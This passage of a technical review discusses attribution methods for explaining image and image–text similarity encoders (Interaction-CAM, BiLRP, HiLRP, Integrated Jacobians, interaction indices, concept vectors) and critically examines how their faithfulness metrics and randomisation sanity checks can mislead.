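Interaction-CAM, which Sammani and colleagues propose in the revision, uses gradients and can therefore measure similarity before or after the head. It extends Grad-CAM by giving more weight to features that both images activate. If $A_1^k$ and $A_2^k$ are the grids of feature $k$ in the two images, the maps are

$$E_1=\sum_k\big[j^k g_1^k\big]_+A_1^k,\qquad E_2=\sum_k\big[j^k g_2^k\big]_+A_2^k,$$

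where $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative values to zero. The joint activation $j^k$ is the feature's pooled value in the first image multiplied by its pooled value in the second. A fur feature that is strong in both pictures gets a large $j^k$, and one that is strong in only one picture gets a small $j^k$. The revision tests average pooling, max pooling and an attention-based version.

The gradient interaction starts from a table that compares the gradient grids of every pair of features:

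$$G^{kl}=\sum_p\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{1,p}}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^l_{2,p}},\qquad g_1^k=\max_l G^{kl},\qquad g_2^l=\max_k G^{kl}.$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass per pair of images, plus a 2,048 by 2,048 table for a ResNet-50. The scores do not sum to a fixed value.

The joint activation compares whole-image values, so it does not record where in each image the feature occurs. With dot products and average pooling, all three second pictures in the earlier table give the same two uniform maps. The revision includes examples where the maps of two views highlight the same place, such as the area around a wolf's eye. The maps contain no links between positions, so it is plausible that the encoder matched eye with eye, but this is the viewer's inference.

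The gradient interaction also has an unintended effect on networks with average pooling. In these networks, a feature's gradient is the same at every position, so the table reduces to $G^{kl}=c_kd_l/P$, where $c_k$ and $d_l$ are the gradients for the pooled features of the two images. Taking the maximum can then turn a negative gradient into a positive weight.

Suppose the pooled embeddings are $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, with a cosine of 0.96. The gradients are $(0.045,-0.034)$ for the first embedding and $(-0.034,0.045)$ for the second. Increasing the first image's second feature would lower the similarity, so the revision's Grad-CAM baseline would drop that feature. In the table, however, its negative gradient is multiplied by the negative gradient of the second image's first feature, which gives a positive product. Interaction-CAM therefore gives the feature a little over half the weight of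 the first image's first feature. This means it can highlight a region because of a feature that lowers the similarity.

Vision transformers that summarise the image in a separate class token lack this averaging step, so their gradients vary by position and the table contains more information. In the revision's benchmarks, Interaction-CAM and similarity decomposition score about equally on most measures for the ResNet-50 encoders.

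### BiLRP

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, keep the pairs all the way to the pixels. Their starting point is a linear encoder with weight matrix $W$, whose columns are $w_i$. For two images $x$ and $x'$,

$$(Wx)\cdot(Wx')=\sum_{i,i'}(w_i\cdot w_{i'})\,x_i\,x'_{i'},$$

so each pair of pixels has its own share of the dot product. A deep ReLU network without constant terms behaves in a similar way for a given image. Its output equals its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all pixels, multiplied by the image. An analyst can therefore compute an input-times-gradient map for each embedding coordinate $m$ in both images and combine them:

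$$R_{ii'}=\sum_{m}R_{im}\,R'_{i'm}.$$

Eberle and colleagues call this baseline "Hessian × Product". It is exact for such networks but inherits the noise of deep gradients. Their own method, BiLRP, uses the same formula but computes the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes each coordinate's value backwards and divides it among the inputs of every layer. For inputs $a_j$ with weights $w_{jk}$, the rule is

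$$R_{jm}=\sum_k\frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}(w_{j'k}+\gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\,R_{km},$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The constant $\gamma$ limits how much positive and negative contributions can inflate each other. Take a unit with relevance 1 whose inputs contribute 3 and −2. With $\gamma=0$, which reproduces the baseline, the inputs receive relevance of 3 and −2. With $\gamma=0.25$, they receive about 2.14 and −1.14. Both pairs add to 1, but the second has smaller magnitudes, so less noise builds up over many layers.

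For ReLU networks without constant terms, the scores of all pixel pairs add up to the dot product of the two embeddings. Dividing each score by the product of the embeddings' lengths makes the scores add up to the cosine similarity. Practical networks usually have constant terms, so these sums are only approximate for them.

BiLRP takes one backward pass per coordinate and image. That makes 4,096 passes for the 2,048 coordinates of a ResNet-50, or 256 after SimCLR's 128-number projection head. In some experiments, Eberle and colleagues added a layer that reduces the number of coordinates. The billions of pixel pairs need not be stored, because the score of any two regions $U$ and $V$ follows from the separate maps:

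$$R_{UV}=\sum_m\Big(\sum_{i\in U}R_{im}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i'\in V}R'_{i'm}\Big).$$

After the backward passes, an analyst can therefore compare head with head and head with paws almost at once.

To test BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues wrote a similarity function whose correct explanation they knew and trained a network to copy it exactly. They report that BiLRP with a positive $\gamma$ explains the network better than the baseline does. They also applied the method to image pairs, using features from the supervised VGG-16 classifier and from a model built for pages of historical astronomical tables, but they did not test it on a two-view model.

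### Relevance propagation in vision transformers

Sammani and colleagues criticise BiLRP because the analyst has to choose a rule for each layer and derive new ones for components such as batch normalisation and attention. For vision transformers, *HiLRP* (September 2026) reduces this work by sorting the operations into four types, each with one rule:

- Linear maps divide relevance by contribution, with the same $\gamma$ adjustment as BiLRP.
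- When the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, such as attention weights and the values they combine, the rule treats one as constant and sends all the relevance through the other.
- Normalisations and gates keep their denominator or gate constant.
- Operations that only rearrange patches pass relevance on unchanged.

The rule for normalisations also treats the embedding lengths in the cosine as constant, which prevents the relevance from summing to zero. The same problem arises inside the network, because its normalisation layers are also unaffected by the scale of their input. In the HiLRP experiments on five transformers that shrink their patch grid in stages, an older method without suitable rules produced a total relevance of zero on four and about three times the class score on the fifth. The maps still located objects well, because a map that sums to zero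 still has a highest point. The total is therefore worth checking even when a map looks reasonable.

With the new rules, the scores keep their exact total down to the patch embeddings but not down to the pixels. On the same five transformers, the pixel scores added up to between 0.13 and 0.77 times the class score, so pixel scores can't be read as percentages of the similarity.

For a self-supervised encoder, HiLRP traces the cosine similarity of two views to the pixels of one of them in a single forward and backward pass. This takes much less computation than BiLRP, but it produces a single map that doesn't show how pairs of regions contribute to the similarity. Eberle and colleagues note that BiLRP's formula also accepts maps from other techniques, so the two methods could be combined. The combination would take 1,536 backward passes for a ViT-B, a common transformer size with 768 coordinates.

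*HiLRP* tests the label-free version on pairs of a photograph and its mirror image, using 30 images and six ViT-B encoders with different pretraining. CLIP's maps were the worst at locating objects. The paper concludes that the training objective, rather than the architecture, determines what an encoder uses as evidence. The experiment can show that training matters, but it can't show that training matters more than architecture because all six encoders have the same architecture.

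It is also unclear how much these maps depend on mirroring. If an encoder gives the photograph and its mirror image the same embedding, and the embedding lengths are held constant, the cosine similarity has the same gradient as a scaled dot product between the embeddings of the photograph and an identical copy. The map then shows which pixels produce the embedding, and any other change that left the embedding unchanged would give the same map. Comparing the photograph with an unflipped copy would show whether the flip affected the map.

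The paper's other similarity example, presented only as an illustration, uses image–text pairs. CLIP gave a koala photograph a similarity of 0.33 with a caption naming a koala and 0.20 with one naming a car. The attribution assigned more positive relevance to the animal with the koala caption than with the car caption.

### Integrated Jacobians

Möller and colleagues extended Integrated Gradients to two encoders in a method called Integrated Jacobians. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, apply it to CLIP. Let $f$ and $g$ be the encoders, $x$ and $y$ their inputs, and $x_0$ and $y_0$ uninformative reference inputs. Each pair of input features gets the score

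$$A_{ij}=(x-x_0)_i\,\big(\bar J_f^\top\bar J_g\big)_{ij}\,(y-y_0)_j,\qquad \bar J_f=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\big(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0)\big)\,d\alpha,$$

with $\bar J_g$ defined in the same way. As *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out, BiLRP also multiplies two Jacobian-like matrices, but obtains them from its propagation rules instead of from interpolated inputs.

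The fundamental theorem of calculus gives $\bar J_f(x-x_0)=f(x)-f(x_0)$, so the scores add up to

$$\big(f(x)-f(x_0)\big)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

This equals the dot product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ if the reference embeddings are zero. In practice they are only close to zero, but Shankar and colleagues report that Möller and colleagues found that ignoring them changes the scores very little. If $f$ scales its output to length one, the reference embedding also has length one and may no longer be negligible. Explaining the unscaled dot product and then dividing the scores by the lengths of $f(x)$ and $g(y)$ avoids this problem.

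In a ReLU network without constant terms, the Jacobian stays the same along the line from a black image to the photograph, so Integrated Jacobians gives exactly the "Hessian × Product" scores and the interpolation only adds computation. Interpolation can change the scores in transformers, whose Jacobians vary along the path. With 512 coordinates and 50 steps, a direct implementation needs 25,600 backward passes for each of the two inputs.

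Shankar and colleagues studied image–text pairs using 18 scenes from an eye-tracking study. In one scene, a boy sits among a cake and several toys. People who hear "the boy will eat" tend to look at the cake before the speaker mentions it, but "the boy will move" does not have this effect. Shankar and colleagues added up the word–patch scores for each partial sentence and subtracted the other objects' average share from the cake's share. Across four CLIP models, this difference was 0.23 to 0.32 higher after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move".

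A single map for the whole sentence could not have shown this, because the result depends on separating the verb from the later word "cake". However, Shankar and colleagues chose their method of processing the scores because it worked best among several options, which may have made the effect look larger. They set negative scores to zero, since they consider them unreliable, and rescaled the rest to add up to one, so the scores no longer add up to the similarity.

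### Interaction indices for images and text

Interaction indices measure pairs by hiding parts of the input, so they do not need gradients. They come from the theory of cooperative games, which divides a joint result among players. Here the players are image patches and words, and $v(S)$ is the similarity when only the features in $S$ are visible. The interaction of features $i$ and $j$ is the extra effect of showing both:

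$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

In the head-and-paws example, hiding a region sets its vector to zero and the similarity is a dot product, so $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ equals the cross term of the two regions for every $S$, and two regions of the same picture have an interaction of zero. With cosine similarity, hiding a region also changes the length of the embedding, so two regions of the same picture can interact.

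Because $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ usually depends on what else is visible, an index has to average it. The Shapley–Taylor index for $d$ features uses

$$\psi_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{2}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}\,\Delta_{ij}(S),$$

where $S$ runs over all sets without $i$ and $j$. Together with the effect of each feature on its own, these values add up to the change in similarity from a fully hidden input to a fully visible one. FIxLIP, which Baniecki and others proposed in 2025 for image–text encoders, uses weighted Banzhaf interactions instead. These average over sets in which each remaining feature is visible with a fixed probability, and they generally do not have a fixed total.

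The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give about a million sets. Because the image and caption are encoded separately, ten image regions and ten words require only 1,024 encoded versions of the image and 1,024 of the caption. Each combination then takes one dot product. An image with 196 patches still requires grouping the patches or sampling sets at random.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, start from an existing attribution map and measure how each word changes it. Let $\nu_i(S)$ be the score of patch $i$ when the caption contains only the words in $S$. For a caption of $n$ words, the meta-attribution of word $j$ to patch $i$ is its average effect on that score, known as its Shapley value:

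$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\big[\nu_i(S\cup\{j\})-\nu_i(S)\big].$$

Suppose a patch scores 0.1 with no words, 0.2 with "black", 0.5 with "dog" and 0.9 with "black dog". Adding "black" raises the score by 0.1 without "dog" and by 0.4 with it, so its meta-attribution is the average, 0.25. The same calculation gives "dog" 0.55. These two values and the starting score of 0.1 add up to 0.9, the patch's score for the full caption. They add up to that score even if the original map misrepresents the encoder and the score is misleading.

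Baniecki and colleagues tested this on grids of four photographs, each of a different object, with captions that name one to four of the objects. They measured the share of interaction that links each object word to the correct photograph. The results below are for a CLIP ViT-B/16. exCLIP is Integrated Jacobians applied to CLIP.

| Method | One object | Two objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
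| Grad-ECLIP (gradient-based map) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attributions of Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Attention-based map | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attributions of the attention map | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| exCLIP | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

An ordinary map assigns the same patches to every word, so it cannot link each word to its own object when there are several. Its average share of correct links is exactly a quarter with four objects and at most a half with two. Among the methods that produce pairs, meta-attributions of the attention map do best on this model, but on the larger MetaCLIP-2 they tie with exCLIP at 0.86 for four objects.

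Meta-attributions need one map for each subset of words, so eight words need 256 maps, which give the results for all patches at once. Baniecki and colleagues report that FIxLIP and exCLIP take much longer. They tested similarity only on image–text pairs. For two images, the patches of the second would replace the words, and an analyst would have to group them into perhaps ten regions to keep the number of maps manageable.

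### Which concepts two images share

Even a complete table of region pairs shows only where two images match. If it links a striped shirt to a striped blouse, the encoder may have responded to the stripes, the neckline or the colour. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, separate these possibilities for image pairs. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

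$$h_1\approx\sum_k u_{1k}v_k.$$

Each direction $v_k$ is a candidate concept, and $u_{1k}$ is its strength in the first image. To measure the importance of a concept, they subtract it from each embedding in turn and add up the two losses of similarity:

$$e_k=\big[s(h_1,h_2)-s(h_1-u_{1k}v_k,\,h_2)\big]+\big[s(h_1,h_2)-s(h_1,\,h_2-u_{2k}v_k)\big].$$

If $s$ is a dot product and the autoencoder reproduces both embeddings exactly, the importances add up to twice the similarity. This sum is not guaranteed when $s$ is cosine similarity. Once the autoencoder exists, explaining a pair requires no further encoder runs.

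Roberts and colleagues applied the method to DINOv3 embeddings of clothing photographs, with a set of 1,500 concepts. For the striped shirt and blouse, the strongest examples of the most important concept were patches of striped fabric, and the concept's heatmap covered the stripes. Other concepts seemed to represent the neckline, curves and the contrast between a garment and its background. The last has little to do with fashion, so someone building a clothing search might want to remove it. The method finds concepts without labels, but a person has to name them by looking at the example patches, and could easily give a mixed concept too narrow a name.

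Subtracting a concept also avoids some of the unnaturalness of masked images. Roberts and colleagues arranged small photographs in two-by-two collages and removed one photograph's content by altering its pixels or subtracting its concept. They then scored how far the resulting embeddings lay from ordinary ones. For DINOv3, subtraction scored 0.84, compared with 1.28 for heavy blur and 1.50 for a black patch. However, an embedding near ordinary ones need not correspond to any possible picture, and Roberts and colleagues say they do not know what these changes would look like as pixels.

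The explanations were tested with a linear regression that predicts the similarity of two images from the pair's concept importances. Averaged over six encoders, it explained 94% of the variance in cosine similarity on unseen pairs, compared with 73% for importances from blurring and 74% for gradients. With 500 concepts, blurring reached 83%. The 94% result shows that the importances together contain most of the information about the similarity score, but individual importances could still be wrong because the regression can reweight them freely.

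With 2,000 concepts, the regression did far worse than predicting the average similarity for every pair, probably because 2,400 training pairs are too few to estimate 2,000 weights reliably. The result is therefore only weak evidence that 2,000 concepts would explain individual pairs badly.

Concepts have cross terms too. With exact reconstruction, the dot product of two embeddings is

$$h_1\cdot h_2=\sum_{k,l}u_{1k}\,u_{2l}\,(v_k\cdot v_l),$$

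and $e_k$ adds up all the terms that involve concept $k$ in either image. A concept can therefore seem important to a match even if only one image contains it. In one pair of collages, removing the truck from the first lowered the similarity, although the second contained a car and no truck. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to features that trucks and cars share, such as wheels and windows. Listing the terms for pairs of concepts would show that the encoder had linked the truck to the car, which a ranked list of single concepts leaves out.

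## How the maps are scored and how far the scores can be trusted

Nobody has a correct attribution map of a deep encoder to compare a new map with. Researchers instead alter an image according to its map and record how the model's output changes, or they alter the image or the model and record how the map changes. Sammani and colleagues adapted several of these tests from classifiers to pairs of images.

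### Scoring a pair of maps

- Deletion sets pixels to a constant value, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the area under the curve of similarity against the share of pixels removed. Lower is better.
- Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A larger area is better.
- Average drop multiplies the image by its map, which darkens everything the map does not highlight, and measures the share of similarity lost. If pair $i$ has similarity $s_i$ before and $O_i$ after, the average drop over $N$ pairs is

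$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,s_i-O_i)}{s_i}.$$

- Maximum sensitivity adds the same slight noise to both images and computes the maps again. If $e$ is the original map and $e'$ the new one, the change is $\lVert e-e'\rVert/\lVert e\rVert$. The score takes the largest change over several rounds of noise and averages it over the two images. Lower is better.

Deletion, insertion and average drop each have a simultaneous and a conditional form. Simultaneous scoring alters both images at once, each according to its own map. Conditional scoring alters one image and leaves the other whole, then swaps their roles and averages the results. This takes twice as long, but Sammani and colleagues consider it more faithful. Simultaneous scoring relies on the top pixels of one image corresponding to the top pixels of the other, which their methods do not ensure.

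The scores use a cosine in place of a class probability. A cosine can be negative, so a fall from 0.1 to −0.1 counts as an average drop of 200%. Encoders also differ in the similarity they give to unrelated photographs. If one encoder gives such pairs 0.5 and another gives them 0, maps of the same quality will have a much higher deletion score on the first. Readers can therefore use the scores to rank methods on one encoder, but not to tell which encoder has the better maps.

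### Guided backpropagation accounts for most of the gain

The 2022 preprint scored its methods on 600 ImageNet validation images and three encoders. The 2023 revision used 2,000 images and five encoders. The table shows the conditional insertion scores for SimCLRv2 1x from both versions.

| Method | 2022 preprint | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.556 | 0.558 |
| Averaged Transforms | 0.556 | 0.557 |
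| Input times gradient, guided | 0.675 | 0.678 |
| Averaged Transforms, guided | 0.676 | 0.680 |

In the revision, guided backpropagation raises the score of input times gradient by 0.120 and that of Averaged Transforms by 0.123. Averaging over augmentation strengths changes the score by −0.001 without guided backpropagation and by 0.002 with it. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from guided backpropagation, and the benchmark scores are almost no reason to prefer Averaged Transforms to a single gradient. The preprint shows the same pattern on Barlow Twins, where guided backpropagation raises both methods' scores from about 0.49 to 0.70.

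The revision's tables have no error bars, so it is unclear whether a difference of 0.002 is more than noise. If scores varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 2,000 images would have a standard error of about 0.003. Both methods are scored on the same images, so the standard error of their difference could be much smaller. Publishing the average per-image difference with its standard error would make this clear.

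The revision reports that Averaged Transforms takes 0.41 seconds and SmoothGrad takes 2.26 seconds, 5.5 times as long. The published implementation uses nine comparisons for Averaged Transforms and 50 noisy ones for SmoothGrad, 5.6 times as many, so the number of passes probably explains the entire difference. SmoothGrad with nine samples should be about as fast as Averaged Transforms, though its maps would be noisier than with 50.

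### Scattered maps and broad maps

The preprint's results for SimCLRv2 1x show how much the ranking depends on the test.

| Method | Insertion, both | Insertion, one | Deletion, both | Deletion, one | Average drop, both | Average drop, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional occlusion | 0.774 | 0.606 | 0.747 | 0.220 | 0.146 | 0.308 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.779 | 0.621 | 0.765 | 0.239 | 0.139 | 0.293 |
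| Input times gradient | 0.896 | 0.556 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.934 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.897 | 0.606 | 0.913 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.858 |
| Averaged Transforms, guided | 0.900 | 0.676 | 0.918 | 0.079 | 0.045 | 0.816 |

"Both" means simultaneous scoring and "one" means conditional scoring. Input times gradient scores clearly better than occlusion on conditional deletion, but worse by an even wider margin on conditional average drop. The revision gives nearly the same figures, with input times gradient at about 0.10 against occlusion's 0.22 for deletion, and 0.93 against 0.30 for average drop.

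The shape of the maps could explain both results, even if the maps describe the encoder equally well. The highest-scoring pixels of a gradient map are scattered over the picture, so deleting them soon ruins the dog's fur texture and outlines. An occlusion map is smooth, so deletion removes one compact region and leaves the rest of the dog untouched.

Average drop instead favors occlusion maps over gradient maps. A gradient map has a few very high values and many near zero, so multiplying the photograph by it leaves a nearly black picture. An occlusion map has broad regions of medium value, so much of the photograph stays visible.

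Scoring two random maps would show how large these effects are. One would give every pixel an independent random value, and the other would be a smooth random pattern as coarse as an occlusion map. If the scattered map also did much better on deletion and much worse on average drop than the smooth one, an analyst should compare each method only with a random map of the same texture. Blurring the gradient maps before scoring would be another check. Sammani and colleagues sometimes blur maps for display but score them unblurred, so the smooth map in a figure may not be the version they scored.

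### Why simultaneous deletion stays near 0.9

The area under the curve for the gradient methods stays near 0.9 when the test removes pixels from both images. Sammani and colleagues attribute this to the remaining context.

Simultaneous deletion ends with every pixel in both images set to the same constant value. The two images are then identical, so every curve ends at a cosine of exactly 1, however good the map is. Context cannot explain this match, because none is left in either image. The preprint mentions the same problem in another experiment, which synthesises pairs of images with high similarity, and gives two black images as an example of a meaningless solution.

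The following invented similarities show what this does to the area.

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one image | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| From both images | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.76 |

The second curve falls at first, as it should for a useful map, but the later rise hides this in the total.

Average drop supports the same conclusion. Multiplying one image by its input-times-gradient map lowers the similarity by 93%, so the encoder represents what remains very differently from the whole photograph. Multiplying both images by their maps lowers the similarity by only 5%. The two masked images may match because both are almost black, or because both contain the same faint edges of the same dog, which would be a form of context.

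Repeating the test with unrelated photographs would help show whether the similarity comes from the remaining context or from the shared darkness. Photographs of a dog and a bus share little context, so if their similarity climbs towards 0.9 as the test darkens both, the darkness must be responsible. A second test would fill the removed pixels of each image from a different unrelated photograph. The original pair would then share no blank areas, but the remaining context should still keep their similarity high for a while. Neither test is sufficient alone, because the unrelated fills also add misleading content.

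Blank images probably affect the scores less on Barlow Twins, where the preprint reports simultaneous deletion scores of about 0.6 for the gradient methods. The curve still has to end at 1, but partly speckled images evidently match less well on that encoder. Publishing the full curves would show how much of each area under the curve comes from the final rise.

### Maximum sensitivity and vanishing gradients

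Adding noise inside Averaged Transforms makes its maps more stable on SimCLRv2 1x, according to the preprint's maximum sensitivity scores.

| Method | Ordinary gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1.319 | 1.412 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.207 | 1.696 |
| Averaged Transforms | 1.541 | 1.465 |
| Averaged Transforms with noise | 0.924 | 0.950 |

These are large changes. If two maps have equal length and no negative values, they can differ by at most $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ times that length, and only if they highlight entirely different pixels. A score above 1.41 means that the map's length changed as well. Guided backpropagation makes SmoothGrad considerably less stable, although the maps look cleaner.

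On Barlow Twins, the preprint's scores are very large, at 144 for Grad-CAM, 82 for guided Averaged Transforms and 578 for guided input times gradient. For a map to change by 578 times its original length, the new map must be at least 577 times as long as the old one. The likely cause is a tiny denominator, because the cosine gradient almost vanishes when two embeddings are nearly identical. A few such pairs could therefore dominate the average, even if the pattern of highlighted pixels hardly changed.

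The noisy variant of Averaged Transforms may benefit from the same effect in reverse. Its added noise keeps the compared images from matching too closely, which makes the original map longer and the ratio smaller. Scaling every map to length one before the comparison would remove this effect, and reporting the median would limit the influence of extreme pairs. The revision's table of maximum sensitivity leaves out Barlow Twins, so readers cannot tell from it whether the larger set of images gives more reasonable values.

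Low sensitivity is not evidence that a map describes the encoder, because a map that always highlights the centre of the image would get a perfect score of zero.

### Why object outlines are a poor reference

Many studies, including RELAX and Augmented Grad-CAM, check whether a map falls on a labelled object. Sammani and colleagues reject this test for two-view models because these models only have to find something that two images share, whereas a classifier has to find the object it names. For pictures of two different dogs, they expect the map to cover matching parts, perhaps the ears in both or the ear in one and the mouth in the other. A map that covered both dogs completely would then get the best localisation score even though it was wrong.

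The objection is strongest for tests that measure overlap with a box around the whole object. A map that highlights only the ears would pass the pointing game, which checks only the highest-scoring pixel, but a correct map would still fail if the encoder matched two photographs by their lawns. Localisation tests are therefore useful mainly when the experimenter already knows that the encoder has to use the object, as in a specially constructed task.

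### Randomising the encoder's weights

A map that explains a trained encoder should change when the encoder loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps do this. They replaced a network's weights with random ones in stages, from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation maps did not change, however much of the network was randomised.

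Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. On an Inception v3 classifier, the outline of a bird remained visible after researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero for signed values. The similarity comes from the image itself. If one pixel has the value 0.9 and another 0.1, random gradients of the same typical size will give the first pixel nine times as much attribution on average. The product looks like the photograph even though the gradient contains nothing the network learned.

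Averaged Transforms could have the same problem, because it multiplies the average gradient by the image and its implementation then discards the signs. Sammani and colleagues ran the randomisation test in both versions of their paper but judged the results by eye. In the preprint, they show maps from Averaged Transforms, with and without guided backpropagation, and from Interaction-CAM after every third randomised layer. They conclude that the maps become meaningless and that the methods are therefore sensitive to the encoder's weights.

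That conclusion conflicts with the 2018 result for guided backpropagation, and the pictures are not enough to resolve the conflict because the two experiments used different architectures and explained different outputs. A ResNet-50 also has normalisation layers that use statistics recorded during training. If those statistics stay fixed while the weights change, many units may become permanently inactive or active, and the maps could then degrade for a reason unrelated to learned features.

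Adebayo and colleagues warn against relying on visual inspection, since a plausible map can come from a network that has learned nothing useful. The preprint, however, calls human evaluation the gold standard, although people do not know which pixels the encoder uses.

Measuring the similarity between maps would make the check more informative. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports both rank and Pearson correlations between the maps of its image classifier before and after randomisation. The Pearson correlations are somewhat higher, so more than one measure is worth reporting. For Averaged Transforms, the comparison should include the signed maps before absolute values are taken and the gradients before they are multiplied by the image.

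Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they reached over 95% accuracy on the training images, then compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels. Two-view training has no labels to shuffle, so the closest equivalent would be to pair each photograph's first view with a view of another photograph chosen at random. If the maps stayed the same, they could not be showing what the encoder learned from matching views of the same photograph.

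### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why guided backpropagation maps can change little when a network's weights are randomised. It shows that in a convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input image, whichever output it starts from.

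The argument works patch by patch. A filter $w$ passes a signal only if it responds positively to the patch $y$, meaning $w\cdot y>0$. Random filters that meet this condition point in many directions, but on average they point along $y$. An ordinary gradient adds them up with random positive and negative output weights $v$, so the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so the common direction survives:

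$$\mathbb E\big[\max(v,0)\big]\;\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w\cdot y>0]\big]\;\propto\;\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Take the two-pixel patch $y=(1,1)$ and four filters, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Let each filter occur twice, once with output weight 1 and once with −1. Only $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ respond to the patch. The ordinary gradient is

$$(1,0)-(1,0)+(0,1)-(0,1)=(0,0),$$

while the guided version keeps the positive terms and gives $(1,0)+(0,1)=(1,1)$, which is the patch itself.

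The small size of convolutional filters helps because recovering a small patch takes far fewer random filters than recovering a whole image. In the experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters produced a better picture of a cat than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

In a trained VGG-16 classifier, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image because the convolutional layers block some patches, such as those without edges. The guided map still depends little on the classifier's output. When Nie and colleagues randomised the layers above the trained convolutional layers, the guided maps barely changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the classifier labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed greatly, but the guided map stayed almost the same.

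One test for two-view models is to keep one image fixed and change its partner, which should change the map. If the guided map stays the same, it shows which patches pass through the encoder but gives little information about the match. Correlating the maps across many partners would directly measure how much they depend on the partner, and ordinary gradient maps could be used for comparison.

Image recovery may also explain the high benchmark scores. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model. Edges carry much of the information in a photograph, so removing them first should lower the similarity quickly, and restoring them first should raise it. An edge detector would make a good control in the benchmark. If it also scored near 0.68 on conditional insertion, the advantage of guided backpropagation would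 not be evidence that its maps explain a particular encoder.

### Objections to the randomisation check

The randomisation test also has faults, some of which favour noisy methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods on the test but clearly better when they blurred important regions of an image. This matches the two-view benchmark, where guided backpropagation improves insertion scores despite its poor record on the randomisation test.

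Part of the reason lies in how the test compares maps. One common measure, structural similarity, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1, two maps with a covariance of 0.4 score about 0.4, and two maps of pure noise score about 0. A low value counts as a pass, so random noise gets an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

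The other part is that some similarity between the maps is correct even after randomisation. If the lower layers of an encoder do not respond to a patch of lake, no set of upper layers, trained or random, can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. Skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, preserve even more similarity. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were often strongly correlated, and in those cases a faithful map should not have changed much. ResNet-50 also has skip connections.

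The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained classifiers on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This is compatible with partial image recovery, because the trained layers may have learned to block the irrelevant objects. The experiment also shows that a guided map can contain useful information about training.

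These objections make the test less useful for ranking methods, but a map that stays the same when all the learned weights are gone still cannot explain what the encoder learned. The constructed task is a promising alternative for two-view models. An experimenter could place two objects in every training image and include only one of them in both views. The encoder would have to use the shared object to match the views, so the experimenter would know the correct region in advance.

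### Whether the metrics agree

Faithfulness tests often rank the same methods differently. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds disagreement between insertion, deletion and two other pixel-removal tests, ROAR and ROAD. It attributes this partly to the metrics themselves, citing the high scores of Fake-CAM, a method designed to be useless.

Even on a single test, the ranking of attribution methods can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 classifier with over 2,000 images. The deletion ranking changed considerably depending on whether they replaced pixels with zeros, an average colour, noise or other fills.

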